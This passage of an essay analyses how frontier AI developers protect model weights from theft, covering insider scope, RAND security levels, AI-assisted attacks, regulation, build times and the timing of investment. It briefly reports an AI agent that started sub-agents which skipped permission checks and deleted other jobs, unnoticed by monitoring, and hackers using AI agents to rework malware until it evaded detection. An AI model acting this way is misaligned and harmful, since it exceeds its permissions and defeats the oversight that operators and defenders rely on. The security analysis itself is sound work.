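- checks that the device logging in is an authorised one
- restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store files
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
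- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

Several of these measures would still help against an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw. For example, if outgoing data were limited to 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to copy out. That would give defenders time to notice, provided the limit covers every route out and someone is watching. With two-person approval, a corrupt employee needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

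Outsiders cannot tell how well the ten work. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them from the published report, without identifying the six. It had good reason to, because a list of exceptions would help attackers, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's own assessment.

The same report describes an accident that Anthropic's monitoring missed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and found out only because of the deletions. A human thief who hijacked such an agent would copy files and delete nothing, though Anthropic may have other ways to spot someone copying weights. The company has since added controls that would very likely have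 blocked the agents, but its monitoring of AI use still has gaps on sensitive clusters.

### Who counts as an insider?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect in May 2025, about a week before the company activated ASL-3. It defines insiders as Anthropic's own employees and divides them by their access to the systems that process weights. *Basic* insiders have no access, while *sophisticated* insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access. Under ASL-3, Anthropic commits to protecting the weights only from basic insiders, not from the employees who could most easily take them.

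This explains part of the disagreement about Anthropic's grade. RAND's OC3 class includes an insider with little money but real access, so a system reaches SL3 only if it is likely to stop such a person. A company that only meets ASL-3 would therefore fall short of SL3, as Rosen says. Anthropic may well do more than its standard requires, and the two-person rule is aimed at this kind of insider.

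A second dispute concerns cloud companies. Critics doubt that Anthropic can protect its weights from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own data centres where Claude runs and whose staff can reach the machines that hold the weights. These staff are not Anthropic's employees, so under the policy's wording they are not insiders. If a cloud company used them to steal Claude, that would be corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

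An Anthropic employee has replied that ASL-3 does cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He thought Anthropic was highly protected against them, but did not know in full how it had checked its partners' controls. He also said that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

The reply is more convincing for some of these people than for others. A technician who pulls out a disk gets nothing useful if the files on it are encrypted. But a running model usually needs its weights unencrypted in memory, and a senior engineer who controls the software the model runs on may be able to read them there. Anthropic claims to stop corporate spies under ASL-3 but does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, so the protection it promises depends heavily on which of the two it considers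 that engineer to be.

A cloud company's leaders would risk prosecution and the loss of their customers if they ordered such a theft, so this is probably not the most likely way for Anthropic to lose its weights. A more serious danger is that a foreign intelligence service recruits one of the company's engineers. The service could approach staff at several large companies, which gives it many more potential recruits than Anthropic's staff alone.

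The levels are also less prominent in Anthropic's policy than they once were. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers them in an appendix of notes.

### What the other developers promise

The other large American developers have published their aims in different terms, and some of their documents are more than a year old.

| Developer | Published aim for protecting weights |
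|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Recommends about SL2 for models that help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Lists types of control for dangerous models without naming a RAND level; would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a determined thief who does not work for a state |
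| Meta (February 2025) | For the most dangerous models, protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical |

xAI's aim is close to ASL-3, while Meta's wording is so loose that it would be hard to show that the company had broken it. Google DeepMind is the most specific, but its levels are recommendations for the whole field and do not tell us what it has in force. It recommends the least security for models that help with weapons. This makes sense if the main worry is a state that steals a model for research. It makes less sense if the worry is that a gang steals a model and sells copies, because SL2 is not meant to stop a gang that has picked its target.

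OpenAI's position has changed the most since it wrote its framework. GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for hacking, so OpenAI presumably thinks it now has adequate safeguards. But if the reviews in the *Financial Times* are right, the company's defences may not stop a capable state from stealing a model that can attack well-defended systems.

### What is changing the theft rate?

The rate of theft depends on how many people attack and how well they do it, as well as on a company's defences. AI is making attacks easier, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows with cases of hackers who used Claude.

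One involved a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. The group used Claude to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, AI agents rewrote and retested the malware until none did. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The second case concerned criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to release it. They used one developer's stolen token (a digital pass) to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At a technology provider, they took more than a terabyte of data. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so its size does not protect it at a company that doesn't limit or monitor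 outgoing traffic. Another member of the group broke into a software provider and used it to reach the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Frontier developers also buy software from other companies, and an attacker could try to reach them in the same way.

Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. That would undermine RAND's scale, on which a typical OC4 operation takes 100 people one year. If AI agents did nine tenths of the work, ten people, the size of an OC3 team, could do the rest in the same time. A developer that was safe from gangs in 2024 could then be vulnerable to a gang of the same size in 2026.

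The conclusion goes further than the cases support. The victims included hotel WiFi companies, an airline and other businesses whose defences are probably much weaker than a frontier developer's. None of the cases shows a small group getting past two-person approval or a limit on outgoing data. AI also cannot give a gang a state's other advantages, such as the power to threaten an employee's family or tamper with equipment on its way to a data centre. It narrows the gap between gangs and states most for attacks that rely only on hacking.

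However, Anthropic's report covers only attackers who used Claude and were caught, not those who ran open-weight models on their own machines. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models, so the cases show what attackers can do with weaker models.

States are using such tools against harder targets too. Anthropic has accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude Code tool in 2025 to attack about 30 targets, several of them successfully (Fox Business, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). In December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates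 attacks and can pursue several organisations at once. The accusation comes from American officials and is not proof, but if they are right, an AI company has little reason to think it could keep the same hackers out.

Defenders have AI as well, and frontier developers have better AI than almost anyone who attacks them. They can use unreleased models to search their own code for flaws and to read far more security logs than people could. In August, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies called for a joint effort to strengthen defences against attacks that use AI. Better AI helps developers most against flaws in software, and less against a bribed employee or a careless supplier. Developers also still have to install every fix without stopping their research.

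*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two reasons why Anthropic expects attackers to gain more than defenders for now. Models are improving faster than defences are maturing, and developers keep adding computers from new providers, some with weaker security than others. Each new site that holds a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from.

More frequent attempts can raise the risk of theft even as defences improve. In an invented example, a developer faces four serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The chance of a theft within the year is about 2 per cent. If cheaper attacks raise the number of attempts to 20, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent. Even if the developer then halves each attempt's chance of success, the chance of a theft within the year is still about 5 per cent, more than double the original figure.

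The motive to steal is also growing, partly because of developers' own precautions. Anthropic points out that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities by other means, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. One of these defences replaces the model's visible reasoning with a summary, which is less useful for training a copy. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on text from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what the copies learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time, the defences applied only to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic did not yet consider them very robust. Distillation is therefore still a fairly good substitute for theft, and this motive to steal should grow as the defences improve.

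### What the law requires

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

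A voluntary code of practice partly clarifies what "adequate" means. A developer that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, and must report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within days. METR (2025) published a sample of what a developer might write, drawn mainly from the code, with blank sections for the developer to complete. So the code leaves much of the choice of security level to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed the part on safety and security, and Meta refused.

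The code does not require this security for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Such a model's exposure period is usually over, although a model that is less capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

US federal law imposes no general duty on developers to protect their weights. A rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most advanced secret weights and attached security conditions, but the next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Federal penalties for stealing trade secrets may deter an employee but will hardly deter a foreign spy agency.

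California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers also have to report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

The American government may therefore not know how often anyone tries to steal weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Alper, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile group to access the companies' weights, and for details of the security they used against such attempts.

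Khanna warned that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. The second warning is too strong if China remains short of chips, but his request was sensible. Even a rough count of attempts, with how far each one got, would be better evidence of the theft rate than the public record. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could not force them to answer his letters.

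## Can security be added when it is needed?

A developer can add some protections within weeks, but others depend on buildings, chips and staff that take years to prepare. RAND (2024) thought a company that made security a priority could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. Those recommendations include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, reducing how many people can access them, and hardening the software staff use to work with them. RAND thought the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take much longer, and gave five years as an example.

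RAND attached these estimates to groups of measures, so the build time for each security level has to be partly inferred. Most of the urgent measures belong to SL2 and SL3, which suggests that a company with decent security could reach SL3 in a year or somewhat more. The five-year estimate applies to SL5. SL4 probably falls in between, because it needs special hardware but does not require a company to isolate its weights completely.

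Many measures have a quick version and a slow one:

| Aim | Quick version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Withdraw permissions and require a second person's approval | Vet and monitor everyone who still has access |
| Fewer copies | Move the weights to a few monitored servers | Build an isolated network to hold them |
| Less data going out | Set a limit in software | Build the limit into hardware |
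| Safe use of the weights | Let staff run the model only through software that hampers copying | Use chips that keep the weights secret even from the computer they are plugged into |
| Secure premises | Add guards, locks and searches | Construct shielded rooms |

Experts disagree even about the quick versions. Some of those RAND consulted insisted that weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access to them. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it makes the choice easier, because those researchers pose less of a risk.

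A company can work on several security measures at once, so its build time depends on the slowest. Suppose new chips take 48 months, a building 30, a vetting programme 18 and new access rules 3. Doing these one after another would take 99 months, but a company that starts them all together finishes in 48, and paying the builders to work faster would not shorten that. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for a company that needs several levels within a few years. Such a company should identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start them immediately.

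### A limit on outgoing data

Suppose a developer lets no more than 1 megabit per second leave the machines that hold a one-terabyte file of weights. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending out the whole file would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Research from January 2026 found that weights can be compressed far more than people had assumed, which would shorten that time.

The bandwidth limit only delays a thief, so it is of little use unless somebody notices the intruder. Anthropic took about two weeks to learn that contractors had obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview. In two weeks, a thief could copy 15 per cent of an uncompressed one-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second, or all of it at 10. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for about 14 months, which is long enough to copy the whole file at either speed.

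A tight limit is also hard to combine with a public service. At about four bytes per token, a service sending customers 100 billion tokens a day needs 37 megabits per second for the text alone. A thief using all of that capacity could copy the file in two and a half days. Researchers who read a model's answers inside the company need far less capacity.

This may explain part of a heated dispute among RAND's experts. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The first view is more plausible for a research cluster and the second for a public service.

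A company can limit network traffic in software fairly quickly, but an intruder who takes over that software can remove the limit. RAND's benchmark for SL4 therefore calls for hardware-enforced limits. Neither kind of limit stops somebody from walking out with a disk, so the company still needs guards and searches.

### What takes years

The most detailed public account of the slow measures is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart helps lead. The task force chose to start with the requirements that a company has to plan years ahead. Under the draft, a company would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Each enclave would have a physical limit on its outgoing data, meant to hold even if every other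 protection fails.

The buildings would follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, shielded so that nobody outside can pick up the machines' radio emissions. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Building such a room from the start is easier than converting a data centre full of running machines.

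Security is even harder to add to the chips. An accelerator that met the draft standard would receive the weights in encrypted form and decrypt them only inside itself, so an attacker who controlled the rest of the computer could not read them. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not claim to stop physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to persuade the chip maker to include them while the design can still be changed. If it misses that chance, spending more money later cannot make up for it.

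Progress on this hardware since 2024 has been slow. That year, RAND recommended developing a tamper-resistant device that would hold a model's weights and let out only its answers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needed, and designing and building such a device was still on the list, in eighth place. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off while a chip is using it, came fourth. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, which gives them an interest in more security work but little reason to pretend that the device doesn't exist yet.

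A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough alone. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of trust, each with deeper background checks and closer monitoring than the last, but they are unsure whether this would be enough without the government's help. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that government clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that many of its technical staff were not American citizens. Engineers also did not want to move to remote data centres in the desert, so the draft standard lets them work from secure offices in places like San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links.

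The finished system would be awkward to work in. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to pass tests and receive a digital signature. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and any data above the transfer limit would have to be moved on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could prevent training one model across several sites.

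It is also unclear whether all this would stop a determined state. Under one proposed definition, security is "state-proof" if even a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, which is roughly a 0.4 to 0.9 per cent chance of succeeding each month. A sceptic replied that no security measures could achieve this if stealing the weights really were one of the Chinese state's top three priorities, alongside its own survival. RAND's experts were similarly divided about SL5. A company could therefore spend five years building its defences and still not know whether they would work.

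AI might speed up some of the work. Models can already write code and look for flaws in it, and they will probably be much better at both by the time a company needs SL5. That is a reason to postpone some of the software work, but AI will help less with construction, chip manufacture or background checks. A company that expects a lot of help from AI should start with the physical work.

### Plans that wait for a threshold

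Several AI companies tie their security to what their models can do. They name a dangerous ability, test each new model for it, and promise stronger protection for any model that has it. This is attractive because they don't have to predict when the ability will appear, or pay for strong security while their models are fairly harmless. The promise may also push managers to prepare, because missing a public target is embarrassing.

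The arrangement works badly when protection takes a long time to build. If a company notices D months late that a model has crossed a threshold, and needs B months to build the protection, the model goes without adequate security for D + B months. The company can shorten this gap by setting an earlier threshold as a warning. If the warning comes W months before the real threshold and the company notices it on time, the gap is B − W months, or zero if W is at least B. If the company notices the warning D months late, the gap is D + B − W months, or zero if W is at least D + B.

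If the delay is 3 months, the build time 18 months and the warning 12 months, the gap is 9 months. With RAND's build time of five years, the company would need 63 months of warning to avoid a gap. If a model crossed a threshold in late 2026, the warning would have had to come in the second half of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

A model can also cross a threshold without anyone being sure that it has. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold for automated research at a model that can compress two years of the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 into one. METR, which had inside access, estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of 1.3 to 3. It used a different starting point from the policy's, so its estimate does not settle whether the company has reached the threshold. Even with the same starting point, that range would be too wide to show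 whether a company was above or below a factor of 2.

Another weakness is that each security standard has to be good enough for every model until the next standard takes effect. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, ASL-3 was required once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. ASL-4, which was meant to stop states, was not required until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress as a whole.

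One critic thought that Anthropic might not apply ASL-4 until AI had made its research about five times as fast, and that slow measurement could delay it further. A model that tripled the speed of research might then have been protected only against criminals, although states would have had strong reason to steal it. The critic proposed requiring ASL-4 at the lower threshold. This would have closed the gap in the written policy, but Anthropic would have needed protection against states sooner and had less time to build it.

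A company may also weaken the standard as a model nears the threshold. Anthropic took sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3's scope about a week before it activated the standard, and called the change minor. The same critic suspected that the company had not been ready to meet the old standard, though he allowed for innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and a company that reviews its own readiness will often be tempted to adjust the standard when a finished model is waiting to be released.

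The plans that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by 2025 did not promise SL5 for any model. OpenAI left its highest security standard to be defined later. All three companies allowed themselves to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar protection. These clauses are understandable, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. But security is largely secret, so each company can easily suspect that its rivals are doing less and use that suspicion to justify doing the same.

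### What happened to Anthropic's plan

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, implied that the company would pause development if a model became too dangerous for the protections in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, so what Anthropic does with its policy matters beyond the company.

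Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The new version moved SL4 to the recommendations for the industry and dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower one, and will adopt stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

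Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave his own reasons for it. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross the thresholds that called for protection against states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone, because he expected its competitors to continue development.

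Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade governments to act. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution against biological weapons, and more than nine months and a large trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the evidence about future dangers to remain similarly unclear for a long time, and thinks that a company that paused because of such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

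He thought that under the old policy, ASL-3 had been a definite goal that many teams could work towards, while ASL-4 had felt remote and abstract. Anthropic could either gamble on long shots or improve its security gradually and hope that it would not need ASL-4 soon. He also thought the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause.

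Karnofsky's claim about feasibility fits the other evidence on SL5. Two years from February 2026 is early 2028, and even the SL5 Task Force, which exists to speed up this work, aims for 2028 or 2029. The claim is harder to check for SL4, the level that Anthropic moved to its recommendations, because there is no good public estimate of how long SL4 takes to build.

A critic can accept that two years is too short and still blame Anthropic for having only two years left. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, about 53 months before early 2028, which is close to the five years that RAND gave as an example for the strongest measures. If Anthropic and its suppliers had started on chips and buildings in 2023, the goal might have looked much more achievable. This criticism is partly hindsight, since Anthropic was much smaller in 2023 and RAND had not yet described what SL5 required.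 But the same reasoning applies in 2026 to whatever a company expects to need in 2031.

Williams and Freund also argue that a company's decision to pause would get people's attention in a way that a report calling the risk unacceptable but defending the model's release would not. They add that other developers might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they say, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds every developer. Even without regulation, it could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals.

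They still came to see the change more favourably than they had at first, because they would rather a company were honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it would break. Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals include research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it. In the old promise, Anthropic specified what protection a dangerous model must have but gave little idea of how it would build that protection. The Roadmap at least lists some of the work, so outsiders can ask whether Anthropic has done it.

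### Building readiness first

A company can prepare for SL5 before it needs it. It can build the rooms, order suitable chips, vet staff and test the procedures while its researchers continue to work under looser rules. Then, if its models become dangerous enough, it can move them into the protected system. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to do this within six months of deciding to.

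This way, the company pays for the equipment early but puts up with most of the inconvenience only when it has to. It also needs much less warning. If it notices a threshold 3 months late and takes 6 months to switch, it needs 9 months' warning, compared with 63 if it starts from nothing. But if a developer releases a model after one month and open-weight models match it six months later, the model's exposure period is only seven months. Without any warning, the switch would come too late for the model that prompted it and protect only later ones.

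The task force's timetable has already slipped a little. In May 2025, Thiergart hoped to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, and thought the effort was probably starting about three years late. By March 2026, the target was 2028 or 2029. The later date roughly matches RAND's estimate of five years from 2024, but companies would have to begin the slow work now to meet it.

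Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to create the same option, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and the support they share. A joint programme makes sense for chips in particular, because a single AI company may have too little influence over a chip maker's plans and no reason to pay for a feature its competitors will also get. Thiergart suggests that the government could also offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given level of security.

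A company that switched to SL5 would probably have to stop selling the protected model over the internet. RAND did not think it feasible in 2024 to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and Thiergart has described it as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5 at all. Stopping sales would be a heavy loss for a company that depends on revenue from its best model. It would matter less if the company used that model mainly for its own research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, because the company could keep the model in the isolated network and sell a weaker one.

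Part of the investment might be wasted. A room designed for one generation of chips may not have enough power or cooling for the next, and a company may never need the level of security it prepared for. The company could reduce this risk by starting with a single facility large enough for its most dangerous model and leaving its other data centres as they are. It would also have to practise the move with real researchers and a real model to find out whether it can meet the six-month target.

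Even a company that has already paid for secure rooms and chips may put off switching to them when a model crosses the threshold, because the switch will slow its research and cut its sales while its competitors carry on. The company could decide in advance which test result will trigger the switch and who outside management must agree to a postponement. It could change these rules later, as Anthropic changed its policy, but a delay would no longer be due to a lack of available protection.

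## How much more is security worth now than later?

A developer that puts off strong security for a year avoids a year of expense and slower research, but accepts a year of higher risk. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how the harm from a theft changes over time. If a theft next month would be as bad as one in two years, the first year accounts for half of the danger over those two years. If models are quickly becoming more dangerous, the first year accounts for much less than half, and waiting appears to add little risk.

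### Adding up the harm

Let λ(t) be the theft rate in month t and H(t) the added harm from a theft in that month, including harm that comes years later. Their product is the harm to expect from leaving the weights exposed for that month. For example, a theft rate of 1 per cent and an added harm of $10 billion give an expected harm of $100 million. If security prevents a fraction r of thefts and is in force from month s until month T, when the period under consideration ends, its value is

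V(s) = r ∫ₛᵀ λ(t)H(t) dt.

The integral adds up the expected harm of all the months from s to T. Compared with security that is in force from month 0, security that arrives in month s loses this share of the benefit:

∫₀ˢ λ(t)H(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ λ(t)H(t) dt.

The fraction r cancels out if late security works as well as early security. The theft rate also cancels out if it is constant, which helps because the public evidence about it is poor.

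The formula assumes that thefts are rare and that their harms add up, so that two thefts do twice the damage of one. Sometimes only the first theft matters, for example if the thief publishes the weights and nobody needs to steal them again. The formula then has to multiply each month's expected harm by the chance that no theft has happened yet.

Whether only the first theft matters or harms add up makes little difference while thefts are rare. Suppose the harm from a theft stays constant over 24 months and security stops 80 per cent of thefts. At a theft rate of 1 per cent a month, a 12-month delay loses 52 per cent of security's benefit if only the first theft matters, and 50 per cent if harms add up. At 10 per cent a month, the first figure rises to 72 per cent, because somebody has probably stolen the weights before the security is in place. The first-theft assumption suits a single model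 better than a series of improving ones, since a state that stole a weak model in month 3 would still want the stronger one in month 20.

### What a delay costs

The table shows the share of the benefit of security that a delay loses over 24 months, assuming a constant theft rate, for each of three invented patterns of harm.

| Harm from a theft | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 18-month delay |
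|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| None until month 6, then level | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 3% | 11% | 34% |

The first row might describe a developer whose models can already help with a known weapon and will not become much more dangerous. The second row fits a developer whose next model will be the first worth stealing. The third row is closest to the worry about AI research, that each model might be worth far more to a rival than the one before.

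In the last row, 24 months contain six doublings, so the total harm is proportional to 2⁶ − 1 = 63. The first 12 months contain three doublings and account for 2³ − 1 = 7, or 11 per cent of the total. The first 18 months account for 2^4.5 − 1 ≈ 21.6, or 34 per cent. The second half of a delay therefore does much more harm than the first half.

These figures would be different if the theft rate changed over time. If the theft rate doubled every 12 months while the harm doubled every 4, the product of the two would double every 3 months, and a 12-month delay would lose only 6 per cent. If the theft rate instead halved every 12 months because ordinary defences were improving, the same delay would lose 20 per cent.

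Even when a delay in security loses a smaller share of the benefit, it can lose more money. Suppose a theft in month 0 would do $10 billion of harm, the theft rate is 1 per cent a month, and security stops 80 per cent of thefts. If the harm stays level, a 12-month delay loses half of the benefit, or about $1 billion. If the harm doubles every 4 months, the same delay loses 11 per cent of the benefit, or about $3.2 billion.

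The last row depends heavily on the choice of T. If the harm went on doubling for 36 months, an 18-month delay would lose 4 per cent rather than 34. With a long enough period of doubling, any delay looks harmless, and a company that reasoned this way could conclude every year that waiting another year would lose little. The period must end at some point, perhaps when a rival catches up without theft or a race to superintelligence ends, but nobody knows when that will be.

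Delay loses more of the benefit of security when a company is unsure how long the period of risk will last. Suppose the harm is equally likely to double every 4 months for 24 months, as before, or every 2 months for only 12, reaching the same peak. In the second case, security that arrives in month 12 prevents nothing. Across both cases, a 12-month delay loses 41 per cent of the expected benefit, nearly four times the share lost if the company were sure of the slower course. A company that thinks its models might improve much faster than planned should therefore aim to be ready early, even if it thinks the slower course is just as likely.

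### Having security now and starting on it now

A company might need to start building the strongest protection (SL5) now, even if having it today would be a waste of money. AI Lab Watch wrote in 2025 that strong security was not yet necessary, but that a company could not put SL5 in place as soon as it needed it. Doing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

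The formula can give both dates if we add a cost. With the same $10 billion harm that doubles every 4 months, 1 per cent theft rate and 80 per cent effectiveness, security at first prevents $80 million of expected harm a month. If security costs $500 million a month in slower research and lost sales, it isn't worth having until the harm is 6.25 times as high, between months 10 and 11. But if security takes 18 months to build, the company should have started more than seven months ago.

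If the company starts today, it will be secure in month 18. The next table shows how much it loses if it waits before starting, compared with having security today.

| Work starts | Security in force | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 18 | 34% |
| Month 3 | Month 21 | 59% |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 100% |

A company that waits three months to start loses a further 25 percentage points, more than twice the 11 per cent it would lose by leaving finished security switched off for the first 12 months. The 11 per cent figure should therefore reassure only a company that has already done the slow work or can do it within the year, and it is no reason to start that work a year later.

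The company can partly protect its weights while it builds the strong security. Suppose quick measures, such as cutting access and moving the weights to fewer machines, stop 30 per cent of thefts from month 3, and the strong security still stops 80 per cent from month 18. Over the two years, the strong security alone prevents about 53 per cent of the expected harm, and adding the quick measures raises this to 63 per cent. Strong security from month 0 would have prevented 80 per cent, so the quick measures make up for more than a third of the loss from the delay.

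*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety company Apollo Research, argues that such measures also help by reducing the number of groups that can steal a model, even if they cannot stop the leading cyber powers. In the formula, each group has its own theft rate, harm and r. Security that stops gangs but not states prevents all the harm from gangs' thefts, which may be most of the total harm if a gang would sell copies to anyone.

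Security measures also take time to work well after people start using them. According to the essay, a company cannot just give its staff a new system and some instructions, because researchers would immediately ask for exceptions to do any useful work. If the company also replaces outside software with its own tools, fewer people will have used those tools, so fewer of their flaws will have been found.

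*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses how long repeated testing and repair take to close such gaps. It covers attacks on AI systems in use, but the arithmetic also applies to ordinary software. If a new system has 100 flaws and defenders have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and fixing each one, about 28 flaws will remain after one year and 8 after two. By the paper's bound, they would need 73 months to be at least 95 per cent sure that none remained. The calculation assumes that every repair works and that no update introduces new flaws, which is optimistic for a company that changes its software every day. Starting early therefore gives a company time to repair its defences while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

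A company that counts only its own losses will add security too late. If it expects to bear one eighth of the harm from a theft, its security pays for itself three doublings, or 12 months, later, at about month 23 instead of month 11. This worry is probably realistic. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed executives for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* and found that they gave little, if any, weight to the harm a breach would do to others. Major breaches often reduced a company's earnings for the year but usually had no significant long-term effect on its finances.

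### What has changed since GPT-4

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about timing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "Securing model weights doesn't matter that much right now", because China would gain little from GPT-4 without the methods behind it. He argued that securing weights would matter a great deal once a model was AGI, and most of all if the model could automate AI research.

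Aschenbrenner thought that protecting weights against states would take many years to prepare, and that AGI was a real possibility in three or four. He concluded that a company that wanted protection by then had to begin a crash programme immediately. He also expected that the American government would eventually insist on extreme security, and that imposing it all at once would slow research much more than building it up gradually.

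He was right about GPT-4, whose weights would add almost nothing to what a thief can do at the end of 2026, since anyone can download a far more capable model. A company that had given up a year of research in 2024 to guard those weights against China would have gained very little safety directly, though it might now have the buildings and practice it needs to secure better models.

The case for waiting has become much weaker since then. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as a year ago. These models are much closer than GPT-4 was to the automated researchers that Aschenbrenner feared most, though they still fall short of them. If the harm from a theft has doubled every 4 months since his essay, a theft at the end of 2026 would do about 180 times as much harm as one when it was published. That figure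 is only an illustration, but a company can no longer assume that its most dangerous models are several years away.

Defences have improved more slowly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's security was at level 0 on the 0 to 4 scale in its framework, and Aschenbrenner thought the company might have the best security of any AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or just below SL3, if the reviews reported in December 2026 are right. That is still well short of what is needed to protect against states, and more than two of Aschenbrenner's three or four years have passed.

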